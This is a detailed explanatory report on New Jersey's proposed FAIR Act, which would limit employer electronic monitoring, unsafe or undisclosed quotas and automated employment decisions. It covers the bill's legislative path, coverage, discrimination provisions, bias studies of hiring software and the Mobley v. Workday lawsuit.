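# New Jersey's FAIR Act on workplace AI

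## The bill, the committee vote and the steps left before it could become law

The Fair AI Regulations Act, or FAIR Act, is a bill before the New Jersey Legislature that would limit how employers monitor workers electronically and use software to make decisions about those workers. Supporters also call it the Fair AI Regulations at Work Act. Massachusetts has a different bill with the same initials. The New Jersey bill is S-4075 in the Senate and A-4981 in the Assembly. The Senate Labor Committee advanced it in November 2026. Its official synopsis, on LegiScan's *New Jersey Legislature* page, mentions "public services" alongside employment because part of the bill concerns people who apply for public benefits.

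Committees often amend the bills they advance. The provisions described below are those of the New Jersey text as introduced in May 2026.

### What the bill would do

Under the bill, employers could not monitor workers who are off duty, on leave or on a break, or require monitoring software on a worker's own phone, car or computer. The bill would prohibit work quotas likely to harm health and safety, as well as punishment for missing an undisclosed quota. Before an employer uses a covered system, an independent assessor would have to examine it, and workers and their union would have to receive 60 days' written notice. Employers could not base employment decisions "exclusively or determinatively" on AI outputs. Trained reviewers would need authority to override the system, and workers could appeal harmful decisions to a person. Public employers would have to bargain with unions over AI likely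 to reduce employment. The state could fine violators, and workers could sue them. This outline follows *Not Fired by a Robot* (Gelman, 2026), a workers' compensation lawyer's summary of the text. *NJ lawmakers weigh new limits on AI use in business decisions* (Brodner, 2026) adds that the bill would not ban workplace surveillance outright and would give similar protections to people affected by automated decisions about public benefits.

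A warehouse example illustrates the bill's main terms. Suppose handheld scanners log every item a worker picks from the shelves. This is electronic monitoring because it collects information about the worker's activity by technical means. If the company demands 100 items an hour and issues warnings to those who fall short, the demand is a productivity quota. Software that ranks the pickers and sends a manager the names of the slowest ten is an automated employment decision system, because its ranking helps to make a decision even if the manager has the final say. Employment decisions include hiring, pay, scheduling, discipline, promotion and dismissal. One that harms the worker, such as a warning, is an adverse action. Before using the software, the company would need an impact assessment, which is a written study of its likely effects on the pickers. Human oversight means that a trained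 person reviews the case and can overrule the ranking.

### Earlier New Jersey bills

New Jersey legislators have been trying to regulate hiring software for several years, mostly through bias audits, which check whether a tool selects some groups of applicants less often than others. A 2024 bill from Senator Andrew Zwicker, who now sponsors S-4075, defines an "impact ratio" for these audits as the selection rate for one group divided by the rate for the group selected most often. If a screening program passes 60 of every 100 men and 45 of every 100 women, the ratio for women is 45/60, or 0.75. The 2024 bill also bars auditors with a financial stake in the employer or the tool's vendor.

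A-4909, a hiring bill introduced in the Assembly in December 2022, cleared the Assembly Labor Committee on January 19, 2023, and went straight to the science, innovation and technology committee. The bill tracker Open States shows no action after that, and BillTrack50's *NJ A4909* page lists the bill as dead on January 8, 2024, at the end of the two-year session. In the following session, the technology committee amended a hiring-tools bill in May 2024 and sent it to the labor committee, according to Open States. The committee substitute for A-3854, another text from that session, covered "employment decisions" in its title, but its purpose was still to reduce discrimination, as the New Jersey Legislature's *ACS for A3854* shows. The NJ Employment Law Firm Blog's *New Jersey Bills Would Regulate the Use of AI in Employment Decisions* describes another proposal, about software that analyzes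 video interviews.

The current session has its own hiring bill, A-2726, introduced in January 2026. According to LegiPlex's *New Jersey 2026-2027 Regular Session* summary, the bill would let employers use a hiring tool only if it had passed a bias audit within the past year. Employers would also have to post a summary of the audit online and tell candidates about the tool at least ten days before using it.

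The FAIR Act goes well beyond a bias audit, which compares groups, so a tool that treats every group equally badly can pass. Such an audit also doesn't address quotas that injure everyone who tries to meet them, or employers who track workers at home. The FAIR Act covers employment from application to dismissal. Its impact assessment has a precedent in New Jersey too. Zwicker's earlier *New Jersey Algorithmic Accountability Act* would have required certain businesses to assess automated systems that affect consumers. The FAIR Act would apply that requirement to workplaces and have an independent assessor do the assessment.

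Two other pending bills cover similar subjects and are easy to confuse with the FAIR Act. Senator Troy Singleton's S-1840, the "New Jersey Responsible AI Advancement and Workforce Protection Act" (New Jersey Legislature, *Senate, No. 1840*, 2026), was still pending in the Senate Labor Committee in August, according to LegiScan's *NJ S1840* page. Zwicker has also introduced S-4458, under which companies would report job cuts linked to AI and earn rewards for retraining workers, according to Bergeron's *Zwicker pitches AI jobs bill* (2026).

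### The union campaign and the business response

Zwicker introduced S-4075 on May 4, 2026, and it went to the Senate Labor Committee. Assemblywoman Heather Simmons sponsors A-4981, which went to the Assembly Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. Gelman dates A-4981 to May 7, but the *A 4981* page on the tracker FastDemocracy lists its introduction as May 4. Both sponsors are Democrats. By August, the two bills were among the state's most monitored on LegiScan.

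The New Jersey State AFL-CIO, a federation of unions with roughly one million members, opened its campaign for the bill on September 24 outside the Statehouse Annex in Trenton. Its president, Charles Wowkanech, argued that AI developers collect the rewards while workers bear the risk of an algorithm's mistakes. He also said that a small group of technology billionaires is writing the rules for workplaces where AI is already in use. His slogan was "No one should be fired by a robot." FAIR Act NJ (2026), the campaign's website, makes the same case and presents the bill as a way to give workers a say in how employers use AI.

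The federation does not oppose AI as such. Wowkanech acknowledged that AI can make work safer and more productive, and announced that a training program with Rowan College of South Jersey and the state labor department would begin in October. The federation's position may also be partly political. Pizarro (2026) noted in *Trenton Tackles AI in the Workplace as AFL-CIO Launches FAIR Act Campaign* that state politicians are trying to protect jobs from AI without angering the building trades, whose members stand to gain from data center construction.

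The campaign argues that the matter is urgent because AI is already common at work. According to its site, FAIR Act NJ, nearly half of employed New Jerseyans use AI at work (the site links to Rutgers University for this figure), and nearly a third have to use it. On the site's banner, the second figure appears as a third "of New Jerseyans", which would include children and retirees.

These figures are a poor guide to how many people the bill would protect, because they count workers who use AI themselves, for instance to draft an email. The FAIR Act is mainly about employers who use software on their workers. A warehouse picker whose pace is set by an algorithm might truthfully tell a pollster that they never use AI, and an accountant who consults a chatbot all day may have a boss who uses no automated system. The campaign also reports that more than half of American workers are worried about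 AI in the workplace. That is good evidence of public concern, but the argument about risk depends on how often automated systems make mistakes and who bears the consequences, which the figure does not measure.

Before the campaign began, business representatives made their general case at a June 8 joint hearing of the Senate's labor and higher education committees on AI, the economy and the workforce. Althea Ford and Jack Ramirez, testifying for the New Jersey Business & Industry Association (NJBIA), agreed that jobs are changing and that workers will need new skills. But they said "the answer is not to slow innovation" through restrictive policies that put the state at a competitive disadvantage. They argued that the state should invest in training and encourage companies to adopt AI, or the investment and jobs will go elsewhere.

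Ford and Ramirez offered evidence that AI creates jobs. They cited Morgan Stanley research in which US companies reported a 2% net gain in jobs over twelve months because of AI. They also cited research collected by the Brookings Institution in which companies that invested in AI had 20% higher sales growth over a decade than those that did not, and their headcount grew in proportion. They said that 1% of firms account for nearly 90% of AI-related job postings, and asked lawmakers not to leave small businesses behind.

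This testimony was about AI policy in general and only partly applies to the FAIR Act. Companies that invest in AI may grow faster because they were stronger to begin with. More importantly, the bill would leave private firms free to use AI to build products or enter new markets, which Ford and Ramirez say is the source of much of the growth. The bill would drive investment away only if its assessments, notices and lawsuits were expensive enough, which depends a good deal on how broad its definitions are. The point about small firms seems to me more serious for this bill, because an independent assessment costs a shop with 30 employees far more per worker than it costs a national retailer.

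Seewald (2026) reported in *Macurdy AI bills draw warnings about costs, rapidly advancing AI models* that critics of other New Jersey AI bills also raised concerns about costs in October, as well as about a possible patchwork of state laws.

On November 16, the Assembly Science, Innovation and Technology Committee took up four bills on automated decisions. It advanced the three that deal with insurance claims, tenant screening and mortgage lending. It heard testimony on the fourth, the FAIR Act (A-4981), but did not vote on it. According to Brodner, union leaders and representatives supported the bill and described harmful conditions that they linked to AI, including software that measures a worker's "time off task", while business representatives gave competing testimony.

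### What the committee vote decides, and what remains

A favorable committee vote lets a bill advance, but it does not commit the full Senate to passing it and has no legal effect on employers. This vote is also weak evidence of what other legislators think, because the committee was friendly to the bill. Its vice chair is Zwicker, as the New Jersey Office of Legislative Services' *Committee Meeting of Senate Higher Education Committee and Senate Labor Committee* (2026) transcript shows.

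Zwicker has already seen that a committee vote doesn't guarantee passage. Zwicker and Senator Gordon Johnson, who chairs the Labor Committee, sponsor a bill on driverless vehicles that is on its second attempt. In the previous session, it cleared the Senate transportation committee in November and then stalled over industry and safety concerns, according to the Rutgers Policy Lab (2026).

A Senate bill can go from committee to the floor or, as is common, to a second committee. For example, the Assembly Labor Committee approved a ban on most noncompete agreements by 8 to 2 on December 4, 2025, and the bill went to another committee the same day, according to Faegre Drinker's *New Jersey Noncompete Ban Clears Major Legislative Hurdle* (2025). One Assembly bill from that session, which Open States tracks, went through four committees in the two houses, including the Senate's budget committee.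 It was amended in December 2025 in the last of those committees and again on the Senate floor. The FAIR Act could plausibly face a budget review because it would require the labor department to keep a public registry of assessments and would entitle displaced public employees to severance.

To pass, the bill needs a majority of each house's full membership, which is 21 of 40 votes in the Senate and 41 of 80 in the Assembly. The Senate can move quickly when its leaders want it to. Another bill that Zwicker co-sponsors left the Labor Committee in rewritten form on February 5, 2026, and passed the Senate 24 to 14 on February 24, according to the tracker PRIA. The Assembly then sent it to its judiciary committee. The same could happen to S-4075, and the Assembly has not yet advanced its own version. Both houses must also pass identical text, so if the Assembly changes the Senate's bill, the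 Senate has to vote again.

The bill would then go to Governor Mikie Sherrill, who could sign it, veto it outright or issue a conditional veto, which returns the bill with the changes she wants. The Legislature can accept those changes by majority vote in each house. To override a veto, it needs two-thirds of each house, or 27 senators and 54 Assembly members. If the governor takes no action, the bill generally becomes law after 45 days.

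All of this has to happen before the two-year session ends in January 2028. Bills that haven't passed by then die, though a sponsor can reintroduce them. LegiScan counts 12,136 bills introduced in the 2024–2025 session and 708 completed, or about 6%. The FAIR Act's chances are probably better than that. The 6% is low partly because companion bills are counted twice among the introductions, although only one of each pair can become law. The FAIR Act has also had a committee vote and has a large union federation campaigning for it, which many bills never get. It has more than a year left, compared with about five weeks for the noncompete ban.

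The act would take effect 18 months after enactment, so even quick passage would not change workplaces soon. If the governor signed it in January 2027, employers would have until July 2028 to comply. If it passed in the last days of the session, they would have until the middle of 2029.

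## Which workers and systems the bill covers, and how it treats discrimination

Most of the FAIR Act's duties apply only when an employer uses an automated employment decision system or a monitoring tool, so their scope depends on how the bill defines those terms. Gelman and Brodner describe the duties but do not quote the definitions. The readings of borderline cases below are therefore inferences from the duties and the wording of similar bills.

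### Employers, workers and decisions

The bill covers private and public employers. Neither Gelman nor Brodner mentions an exemption for small firms. New Jersey's existing Law Against Discrimination (LAD) has no minimum employer size, whereas Title VII, the main federal ban on job discrimination by race and sex, applies only to employers with at least 15 employees. But the LAD mostly prohibits conduct, so complying costs a small shop little. The FAIR Act would require the same shop to pay for an assessment even if its software turned out to be harmless.

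Job applicants would have at least some protection, since FAIR Act NJ lists hiring among the decisions in which the bill bars discrimination. But in Gelman's account, the 60-day notice goes to workers and their union, and only workers can appeal. Unless "worker" includes applicants, a rejected candidate could complain of discrimination but could not ask a person to reconsider. The hiring bill A-2726 avoids this problem by requiring notice to candidates.

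It is less clear whether the bill covers independent contractors. The New York State Senate's *A. 8328* expressly covers them by defining an "employment decision" for a contractor as the equivalent decision under the contract. Without a similar clause, coverage in New Jersey would depend on who counts as an employee. The state's wage and unemployment laws treat a worker as an employee unless the company shows that the worker is free from its control, works outside its usual business or premises, and has an independent trade. If the FAIR Act used the same strict test, it would probably cover many delivery drivers whom companies call contractors, but it would not cover a freelance accountant with a dozen clients.

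Employment decisions range from hiring to dismissal, and the New York bill's list also includes job content, productivity requirements and the assignment of work. Including the assignment of work could matter a lot in a warehouse, where software may tell a picker which shelf to visit next several hundred times a shift. If each instruction were an employment decision, the employer would need human oversight of all of them, which is hardly possible. But if no instruction counted, software could give one picker all the heavy items without making an employment decision about that picker.

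### Four borderline cases

In each case, the test is whether the software's output is used to help make a decision about a worker or applicant. A model that ranks résumés clearly meets this test, because its ranking affects who gets an interview and hiring is an employment decision. This is true even if a recruiter chooses from the list, because a recruiter with 300 applications may read only the top 20.

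A spreadsheet formula that totals each salesperson's sales is a harder case. The total is a fact about the past and contains no judgment of the seller. But if the manager adds a column that ranks the sellers and marks the bottom two for a warning, the spreadsheet produces a ranking that helps to make a disciplinary decision, though the arithmetic is no more advanced. Definitions based on technique work badly here. Zwicker's 2024 bill on hiring tools, as the New Jersey Legislature published it, covers systems that use methods such as linear regression, neural networks and decision trees to filter candidates. Any common spreadsheet program can run a linear regression. The Massachusetts bill with the same initials, the Massachusetts Legislature's *House Docket, No. 1458* (2025), includes "data analytics" in its list of methods, and a lawyer could argue that this describes the ranked column too.

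The bill probably covers scheduling software that assigns shifts to named people, because scheduling is an employment decision, but probably not software that only displays a roster a manager wrote. Many products do something in between. A program might predict that a store will need six cashiers on Saturday and leave the manager to pick them. That forecast is about the store, not any one worker, although it can still lead to someone losing a shift. If the program also suggests the six names, it is making recommendations about individuals, and the bill would then seem to apply.

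When a manager asks a chatbot to draft a performance review, whether the chatbot makes a recommendation depends on what the manager types. If the manager has already settled on a rating and wants help with the wording, it doesn't. If the manager pastes in a year of sales records and asks what rating the employee deserves, the chatbot is making a recommendation, and the rating may later affect pay or promotion. The employer may not know which happened. An assessor can examine a résumé ranker before a company installs it, but a general chatbot has no fixed purpose to assess. One manager may use it for reviews while another uses it only for travel plans.

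State officials already treat chatbots as relevant to discrimination law. *Guidance For Employers on Algorithmic Discrimination in New Jersey* (Porzio, Bromberg & Newman, 2026), a law firm's summary of state guidance, names ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot among the AI tools employers rely on.

### The objection that the definitions are too broad

Business groups have objected for years that definitions like these cover ordinary software. CCIA (2024), a trade association of technology companies, argued that the definition in earlier New Jersey hiring bills would probably cover "a simple filter on a job application site." NJBIA's *Senate Legislative Oversight Committee AI Hearing Written Testimony* (2024) described AI as a very broad category of tools, many of them already part of critical industries. Regulating the whole category would therefore affect companies that do not think of themselves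 as AI users.

The US Chamber of Commerce raised a similar concern about a package of New York City bills in October 2026. Tomkowitz (2026) argues in *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals* that broad definitions could cover productivity applications and customer service technology that pose little risk. The Chamber wants legislators to regulate clearly defined high-risk uses instead. The California Farm Bureau makes the same complaint about California's Senate Bill 947 in *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* (2026), saying the bill targets "low-risk applications" of automated decision-making. These objections are all about other bills, but opponents of the FAIR Act could use them too.

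The argument against a narrow definition is that employers can easily avoid it. If a law covers only software that makes the final decision, an employer can have a manager click "approve" and call the tool advisory. New York City's bias-audit law has a similar weakness. Its rules cover a tool only if its output replaces human judgment, outweighs every other factor or overrides conclusions drawn from other factors. An employer can escape them by stating that a score was one of several considerations, which an outsider would find hard to disprove.

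CCIA's example of the simple filter helps its case less than it appears to. How much harm a tool can do depends on what an employer uses it for, and the sophistication of the software is a poor guide to that. A filter that removes applicants for a nursing job who have no nursing license is harmless, but an equally simple one that removes everyone with a six-month gap in employment shuts out parents who stayed home with a child and people who were ill. *Hidden Workers* (Fuller et al., 2021), a report from Harvard Business School and Accenture, found that nearly half of the companies surveyed screened out applicants with gaps longer than six months.

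The business groups have a stronger argument about cost. Under a broad definition, most New Jersey employers might have something to assess. The human resources association SHRM reports that the state attorney general has cited a Rutgers survey in which 63% of the state's employers used one or more tools to recruit applicants or make hiring decisions. Making all of them pay an outside assessor for every filter that checks for a license would be wasteful. Legislators could solve this without narrowing the definition by applying the ban on discrimination to every system and requiring the assessment only for systems that rank, score or reject people on disputable grounds. People would still argue about which systems need an assessment, but an employer could no longer avoid the whole law by relabeling its software.

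### What section 2(j) prohibits

Section 2(j) is the bill's main provision on discrimination. According to Gelman's summary, it would bar employers from using monitoring or decision software to "infer or rely on" a person's protected characteristics, union membership, or traits not directly related to job performance.

The word "infer" makes the provision broader than a ban on biased decisions. For example, software might read employees' calendars and messages to estimate which of them are pregnant or likely to join a union. Under an ordinary discrimination law, a worker usually has to show that the employer then acted on the estimate, such as by denying a promotion. Under section 2(j), producing the estimate would already be a violation. That would help workers, who can rarely find out why they lost a promotion but might be able to show that a product has a "union risk" score.

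The clause on traits unrelated to job performance is the most far-reaching. It would plainly forbid a hiring model from using an applicant's taste in music. It would probably also cover postal codes, which often indicate race. A model given no data on race can still disadvantage Black applicants by scoring people from certain neighborhoods lower. The clause would let a worker challenge the use of postal codes without first proving a racial effect.

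But employers have legitimate reasons to consider some things that do not directly measure performance. Scheduling software needs data on who is free on Sundays. Promotion systems in unionized workplaces often count seniority, although longer-serving employees aren't always better at their jobs. A system might also need to use information about a worker's disability, a protected characteristic, to avoid assigning tasks that a doctor has ruled out. On a literal reading of Gelman's summary, section 2(j) would bar even this use. An exception for accommodations, legal duties and union contracts would cover most of these cases.

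Section 2(j) could also make it harder to test for bias. To find out whether a model treats racial groups differently, testers have to know or estimate the race of the people it scored. When applicants haven't stated their race, researchers often estimate it from surnames and addresses. A court might hold that a separate statistical program for testing is not a "decision system" and so is allowed to make these estimates. If it held the opposite, section 2(j) would obstruct the independent assessments that the bill requires.

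### What the bill would add to existing New Jersey law

Employers in New Jersey are already liable when their software discriminates. On January 9, 2025, the attorney general and the state's Division on Civil Rights issued guidance on "algorithmic discrimination," or discrimination that results from automated decision-making tools. According to the law firm Littler, the guidance confirms that the New Jersey Law Against Discrimination (LAD) prohibits it. Ogletree Deakins quotes the division's reasoning that the LAD "draws no distinctions based on the mechanism of discrimination."

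The guidance defines an automated tool more broadly than most of the bills do. Its definition, as quoted in the National Law Review, includes any technological tool that automates "all or part of the human decision-making process." This breadth has caused little trouble because the guidance created no new duties. Under the guidance, employers also cannot pass their responsibility to an outside vendor, so a company that buys a biased hiring product is answerable for the results.

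In December 2025 the Division on Civil Rights adopted rules on disparate impact. They took effect immediately and apply to employers, labor organizations and employment agencies, according to ADP's *New Jersey Codifies Prohibitions Against Disparate Impact Discrimination* (2026). The rules subject automated tools to the same legal analysis as human decisions, according to Ungovr's *New Jersey*, a guide to state law. They carried extra weight because President Trump had told federal agencies in April 2025 to make disparate-impact enforcement a low priority, which left more of it to states and private lawsuits.

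Disparate impact can be measured by comparing selection rates. Suppose 400 men and 300 women apply for sales jobs, and a résumé model passes 120 of the men and 54 of the women to the interview stage. The selection rates are 30% for men and 18% for women, so the impact ratio for women is 18/30, or 0.6. Under a federal rule of thumb from 1978, a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, is a warning sign. The model would have had to pass 72 women, 18 more than it did, to reach that ratio. With this many applicants, a gap this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times.

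Suppose a small firm uses the same model and passes 12 of 40 men and 6 of 30 women. The rates are 30% and 20%, and the ratio of 0.67 also falls below four-fifths. But chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in three, so the figures are weak evidence of bias. This is a weakness of disparate-impact law for workers at small companies, where there is often too little evidence to prove a case even if the software is biased.

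A low ratio would not decide the case at the large company either. Suppose the model gave women lower scores because it marked down employment gaps. The company could defend itself by showing that it needs this criterion for a legitimate purpose, and the women could answer that another test would serve that purpose and harm them less. The argument under section 2(j) would be shorter. If employment gaps are not directly related to selling, the model may not rely on them, whether or not women have more of them. A worker at the small firm could make that argument without statistics.

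The older law is stronger in other cases. A warehouse might use software that selects applicants by how much they can lift. Section 2(j) would probably allow this because lifting is directly related to the job. But if the software required applicants to lift 80 pounds for work that never requires more than 40, it would needlessly exclude many women, who would have a claim under the disparate-impact rules.

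The union clause also goes beyond the LAD. A separate bill, S-4285, would add union membership to the traits the LAD protects, according to Amendment's *S4285 New Jersey*, and the Senate Labor Committee scheduled it for a hearing on October 1, 2026. Legislators would hardly need that bill if the LAD already covered union members. Federal labor law already forbids most private employers to punish workers for joining a union, so for those employers section 2(j) mainly adds a ban on using software to guess who has joined or might join.

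### Experiments on hiring by language models

Researchers usually test hiring software for bias by giving it résumés that are identical except for the name. An, Huang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, using about 361,000 randomized résumés and five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models scored women higher than men with similar qualifications, and scored Black men lower. If an employer had interviewed everyone above a fixed score, these differences would have changed an applicant's chances of an interview by roughly one to three percentage points.

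*Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions* (Rozado, 2025) also found a preference for women. Rozado asked 22 models to choose between two candidates for jobs in 70 occupations, then swapped the male and female names so that each résumé appeared under both. An unbiased model would therefore choose women half the time, but these models chose them 56.9% of the time. They also chose the candidate listed first in the prompt in about 63% of cases, a larger effect than gender. No discrimination law covers bias based on a candidate's place in the prompt, but section 2(j) might, since that place has nothing to do with performance.

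Small details of a bias test can change its result. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that simple instructions not to discriminate worked well in plain tests, but the bias returned when the tests included realistic details such as a company's name, a description of its culture and a demand to be selective. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, in favor of Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks reduced the differences to below 2.5% by altering how the models represented race and gender internally, which an employer that uses a model through a vendor's website usually cannot do.

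Models can favor people for reasons unrelated to demographic groups. In *AI Self-Preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), Xu, Li and Jiang found that language models preferred résumés they had written. In simulations of 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who wrote their own. A bias audit by race and sex might miss this preference. Section 2(j) would cover it if "trait" includes the style of a résumé.

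Human recruiters are biased too, so the useful comparison is between a model and the people it replaces. In the largest American study of this kind, *Systemic Discrimination among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large companies. The reply rate was 2.1 percentage points lower for applications with distinctively Black names than for those with distinctively white names. That gap is about the size of the one An, Huang and colleagues found in models, though the two studies measured different outcomes. The tests in which models favored Black candidates or women would not give an employer a defense, because both the LAD and section 2(j) also protect white men.

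One large field experiment offers some evidence that automation can reduce bias. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs to an interview with either a person or an AI voice system. Human recruiters then made all the hiring decisions. Applicants interviewed by the AI received 12% more job offers and reported gender discrimination about half as often. These reports reflect applicants' perceptions, which may differ from how the company treated them. Because the AI only conducted interviews, the experiment is evidence for automating interviews but not rejections.

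The direction and size of the bias in these studies depended on the model and the prompt, so they do not show whether hiring software is generally more or less biased than people. Employers have also since moved on to newer models. Both facts favor examining each system, as the bill does, over banning or approving them all. Even a small bias is worrying in a popular model, because it can lead hundreds of companies to reject the same person, while a biased recruiter affects only the applicants to one company. Human review is only a partial remedy, because people often follow biased recommendations.

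### Mobley v. Workday

The leading American lawsuit on hiring software is about whether that kind of repeated rejection is unlawful. In 2023, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued Workday in federal court in California. Many employers use Workday's software to process job applications, and Mobley had applied for more than 100 jobs through it and been turned down every time. One rejection arrived in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he applied, which suggested that no person had read his application.

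Workday argued that it only supplies software and that its customers do the hiring. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate-impact claims continue. She held that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if they had delegated to it the traditional task of screening and rejecting candidates. She saw no good reason to treat software decision-makers differently from human ones, since doing so could make much of discrimination law ineffective. She found the claims legally possible but did not decide whether they were true.

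In May 2025 Lin allowed the age-discrimination claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action, which other people can choose to join. It covers applicants aged 40 and over whom Workday's system had denied an employment recommendation since September 2020. The group could be very large, because Workday had told the court employers rejected about 1.1 billion applications through its software in that period. In July 2025 the judge added applicants whom employers had screened with HiredScore, an AI product Workday had bought. The certification is preliminary, so Workday can ask the court to break up the group once both sides have exchanged evidence. The plaintiffs still have to prove that the software disadvantaged older applicants.

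The case shows how far existing law can reach without a FAIR Act, but it took more than two years to establish who could join the lawsuit. Much of that time was spent arguing over whether a software vendor can be held responsible at all. The New Jersey bill would settle that question by making vendors jointly liable with employers.

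## Limits on electronic monitoring, productivity quotas and the use of worker data

Discrimination law does little to protect workers whose employer monitors everyone equally closely, so the FAIR Act separately limits when and where employers may monitor workers, what pace they may demand and what they may do with the data.

Electronic monitoring relies on technical means and excludes direct observation, so it covers a supervisor who watches a packing line on a screen but not one who watches it from a balcony. An older bill before the Massachusetts Legislature makes the same distinction and names computers, telephones, radio and cameras among the means. Scherer (2023), testifying to the New York State Assembly, listed location tracking, keystroke and mouse-click loggers, sensors, and "scientifically dubious" systems that claim to measure emotions.

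Many of these tools involve no AI. For example, the bill would forbid an employer to follow an off-duty worker with a plain GPS tracker. Its ban on off-the-clock spying is therefore broader than the description on the campaign site, FAIR Act NJ, which covers only spying through "AI systems installed on your devices."

An employer could still use most of these tools during working hours, on its own premises and equipment, if it first obtained an independent assessment and gave notice. The bans apply to particular times and places, which Gelman lists by section: 2(d) covers employees who are off duty, on leave or on a meal or rest break; 2(e) covers required software on a worker's own phone, car or computer; and 2(g) covers surveillance of a worker's home or personal vehicle. Section 2(d) would not give anyone a right to a break. New Jersey requires meal breaks only for workers under 18, so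 for adults the protection during breaks would depend on the employer's policy or a union contract.

New York Assembly bill A. 8328 takes the opposite approach and would ban electronic monitoring unless the tool serves an approved purpose by the least invasive means. Connecticut's *sSB1484* (2025) also lists approved purposes, such as quality, legal compliance and safety, and exempts security cameras in areas open to the public. A list of approved purposes covers future tools too, but an employer can describe almost any tool as quality control. A ban tied to a time or place is easier to enforce, because a record of a worker's location at 9 p.m. on a Sunday is hard to explain away.

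One ban depends instead on the employer's conduct. According to Brodner, employers could not use monitoring tools to interfere with union activity. Federal labor law already forbids most private employers from spying on organizing, so the ban would matter most to workers that law doesn't cover, such as farmworkers. The Center for Labor and Just Economy's *Regulating AI in the Workplace* describes ways for states to limit electronic monitoring without conflicting with the federal law. Tools with more than one use will cause disputes. For example, a camera installed over a loading dock to catch thieves will also record who takes a leaflet from organizers standing beneath it. The employer arguably interferes only when someone goes through the footage to find out who took one.

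### An injured worker, a delivery van and a personal laptop

Suppose a warehouse worker with a back injury is at home on temporary disability benefits, and a colleague tells the employer that he is laying a patio. Employers and insurers often respond to such reports by hiring an investigator to film the claimant from the street. Section 2(d) covers electronic monitoring "or other surveillance" by an employer or a third party acting for it, and Gelman points out that a worker on temporary disability is literally on leave. On that reading, the filming would be unlawful. Sending an investigator who only watched and took notes would also be unlawful, because "other surveillance" is not limited to electronic means.

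The bill does not name insurance carriers, though Gelman thinks it arguably covers self-insured employers. If so, an investigator might be allowed to film a claimant for an insurance company but not for a large employer that pays its own claims. A court might remove this difference by holding that an insurer defending a claim acts for the employer that bought the policy, but then neither insurers nor self-insured employers could have claimants filmed. Employers would have to rely mostly on medical examinations, which are weak evidence about back pain because doctors depend on what the patient tells them. The case for restricting surveillance is that most claimants are honest, and an investigator who follows one for a week also records the family and the neighbors. Legislators could allow surveillance in public places when the employer has written down a specific reason for suspicion.

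In the second case, a courier parks the company's van outside a diner at noon, and the van's GPS unit keeps reporting its position. Existing state law allows this. The New Jersey Legislature's *An Act prohibiting certain employer use of tracking devices* (2022) requires written notice before an employer tracks a vehicle that an employee uses, but it does not require the employer to turn the tracker off at lunch. Inside Privacy's *New Jersey Law Requires Employers to Provide Notice Before Tracking Vehicles* quotes the law's definition of a tracking device, which covers devices meant for the "sole purpose" of tracking movement. A dashboard camera that also records location may therefore fall outside the law.

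The FAIR Act would restrict tracking a delivery van during the driver's breaks if tracking the van counts as monitoring the driver. The tracker shows where the driver is only while the driver stays in the van, although a van parked outside a clinic or a union hall every Tuesday can reveal a good deal about the driver. The employer has a legitimate reason to leave the tracker on, because thieves look for parked vans full of parcels. Under one workable reading, the tracker could stay on, but managers could not look at break-time positions unless the van went missing. During breaks, the employer would have to turn off any camera pointed at the driver's seat.

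Federal rules already include a compromise of this kind. Many drivers of heavier commercial trucks must use electronic logging devices to record their driving hours, but when a driver uses the truck for personal travel, the device reports its location only to within about ten miles. According to LexBlog, the 2022 law does not affect federally required devices. The FAIR Act would need the same exception, or trucking companies could face contradictory duties.

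Section 2(e) bars an employer from requiring a remote worker to install monitoring software on a personal laptop, but that ban would not cover records kept on the company's own servers. If the worker logs in to the company's email and document system, the servers record the time of each login, each file opened and each message sent. Those records could still raise a problem under section 2(d) if the worker answers a message at 10 p.m., unless answering it puts the worker back on duty.

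The word "require" will also cause arguments. A company might let employees work from home only if they accept the software, which may in practice amount to requiring it. The simplest solution is for the company to supply the laptop, though section 2(g) would still limit what it could do with the camera. In 2022 a Dutch court ruled against Chetu, a Florida software company, for dismissing a remote worker in the Netherlands who refused to leave a webcam on all day. New Jersey courts would probably regard a webcam that films someone's living room as surveillance of a home, whoever owns the computer.

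Financial firms have a more serious objection. Federal rules require brokers to keep their business messages. Since 2021, regulators have fined Wall Street firms more than $2 billion because employees discussed business on personal phones and the firms kept no records. Some firms responded by putting archiving software on those phones. Under section 2(e) they would have to issue company phones instead, at some expense, and forbid work messages on any other device.

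### Unsafe quotas and undisclosed quotas

According to Gelman's summary, Section 2(h) prohibits productivity quotas "likely to contribute significantly" to harming workers' health and safety. Under that wording, a quota can be illegal before anyone is hurt, and it need not be the main cause of the harm. A worker would still have to show that the pace itself is dangerous.

The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, a federal research agency, has a formula for the recommended weight limit in lifting jobs. It starts with 51 pounds and multiplies that by six factors, each of which is 1 under ideal conditions and smaller under worse ones. The factors depend on such things as how far the worker reaches, twists and lifts, and how often. For work lasting between two and eight hours, with the load at a low height, the frequency factor is 0.45 at four lifts a minute and 0.27 at six.

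If the boxes weigh 18 pounds and every other condition is ideal, a quota of 240 boxes an hour, or four a minute, gives a weight limit of 51 × 0.45, or about 23 pounds, and the boxes are within it. At 360 an hour, the limit falls to 51 × 0.27, or about 14 pounds, and the boxes are 30% too heavy. An inspector could use this calculation to object to the quota as well as the weight of the boxes. It would not help in a call center or a hospital ward, where the strain takes other forms.

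Section 2(h) protects the health of workers, so it would not prohibit a quota of patients per hour that mainly endangers patients. When discussing software that decides which tasks workers do and in what order, Steffens told the US House committee on education and the workforce about nurses who say they lack the time and staffing to attend to patients.

Section 6(d) would bar an employer from taking adverse action over a quota it had not told the worker about in advance. The employer could still dismiss a worker for missing a quota that was safe and disclosed. The campaign's line that "You shouldn't lose your job because AI says you didn't work fast enough" therefore overstates the protection in the quota rules, though a worker could appeal.

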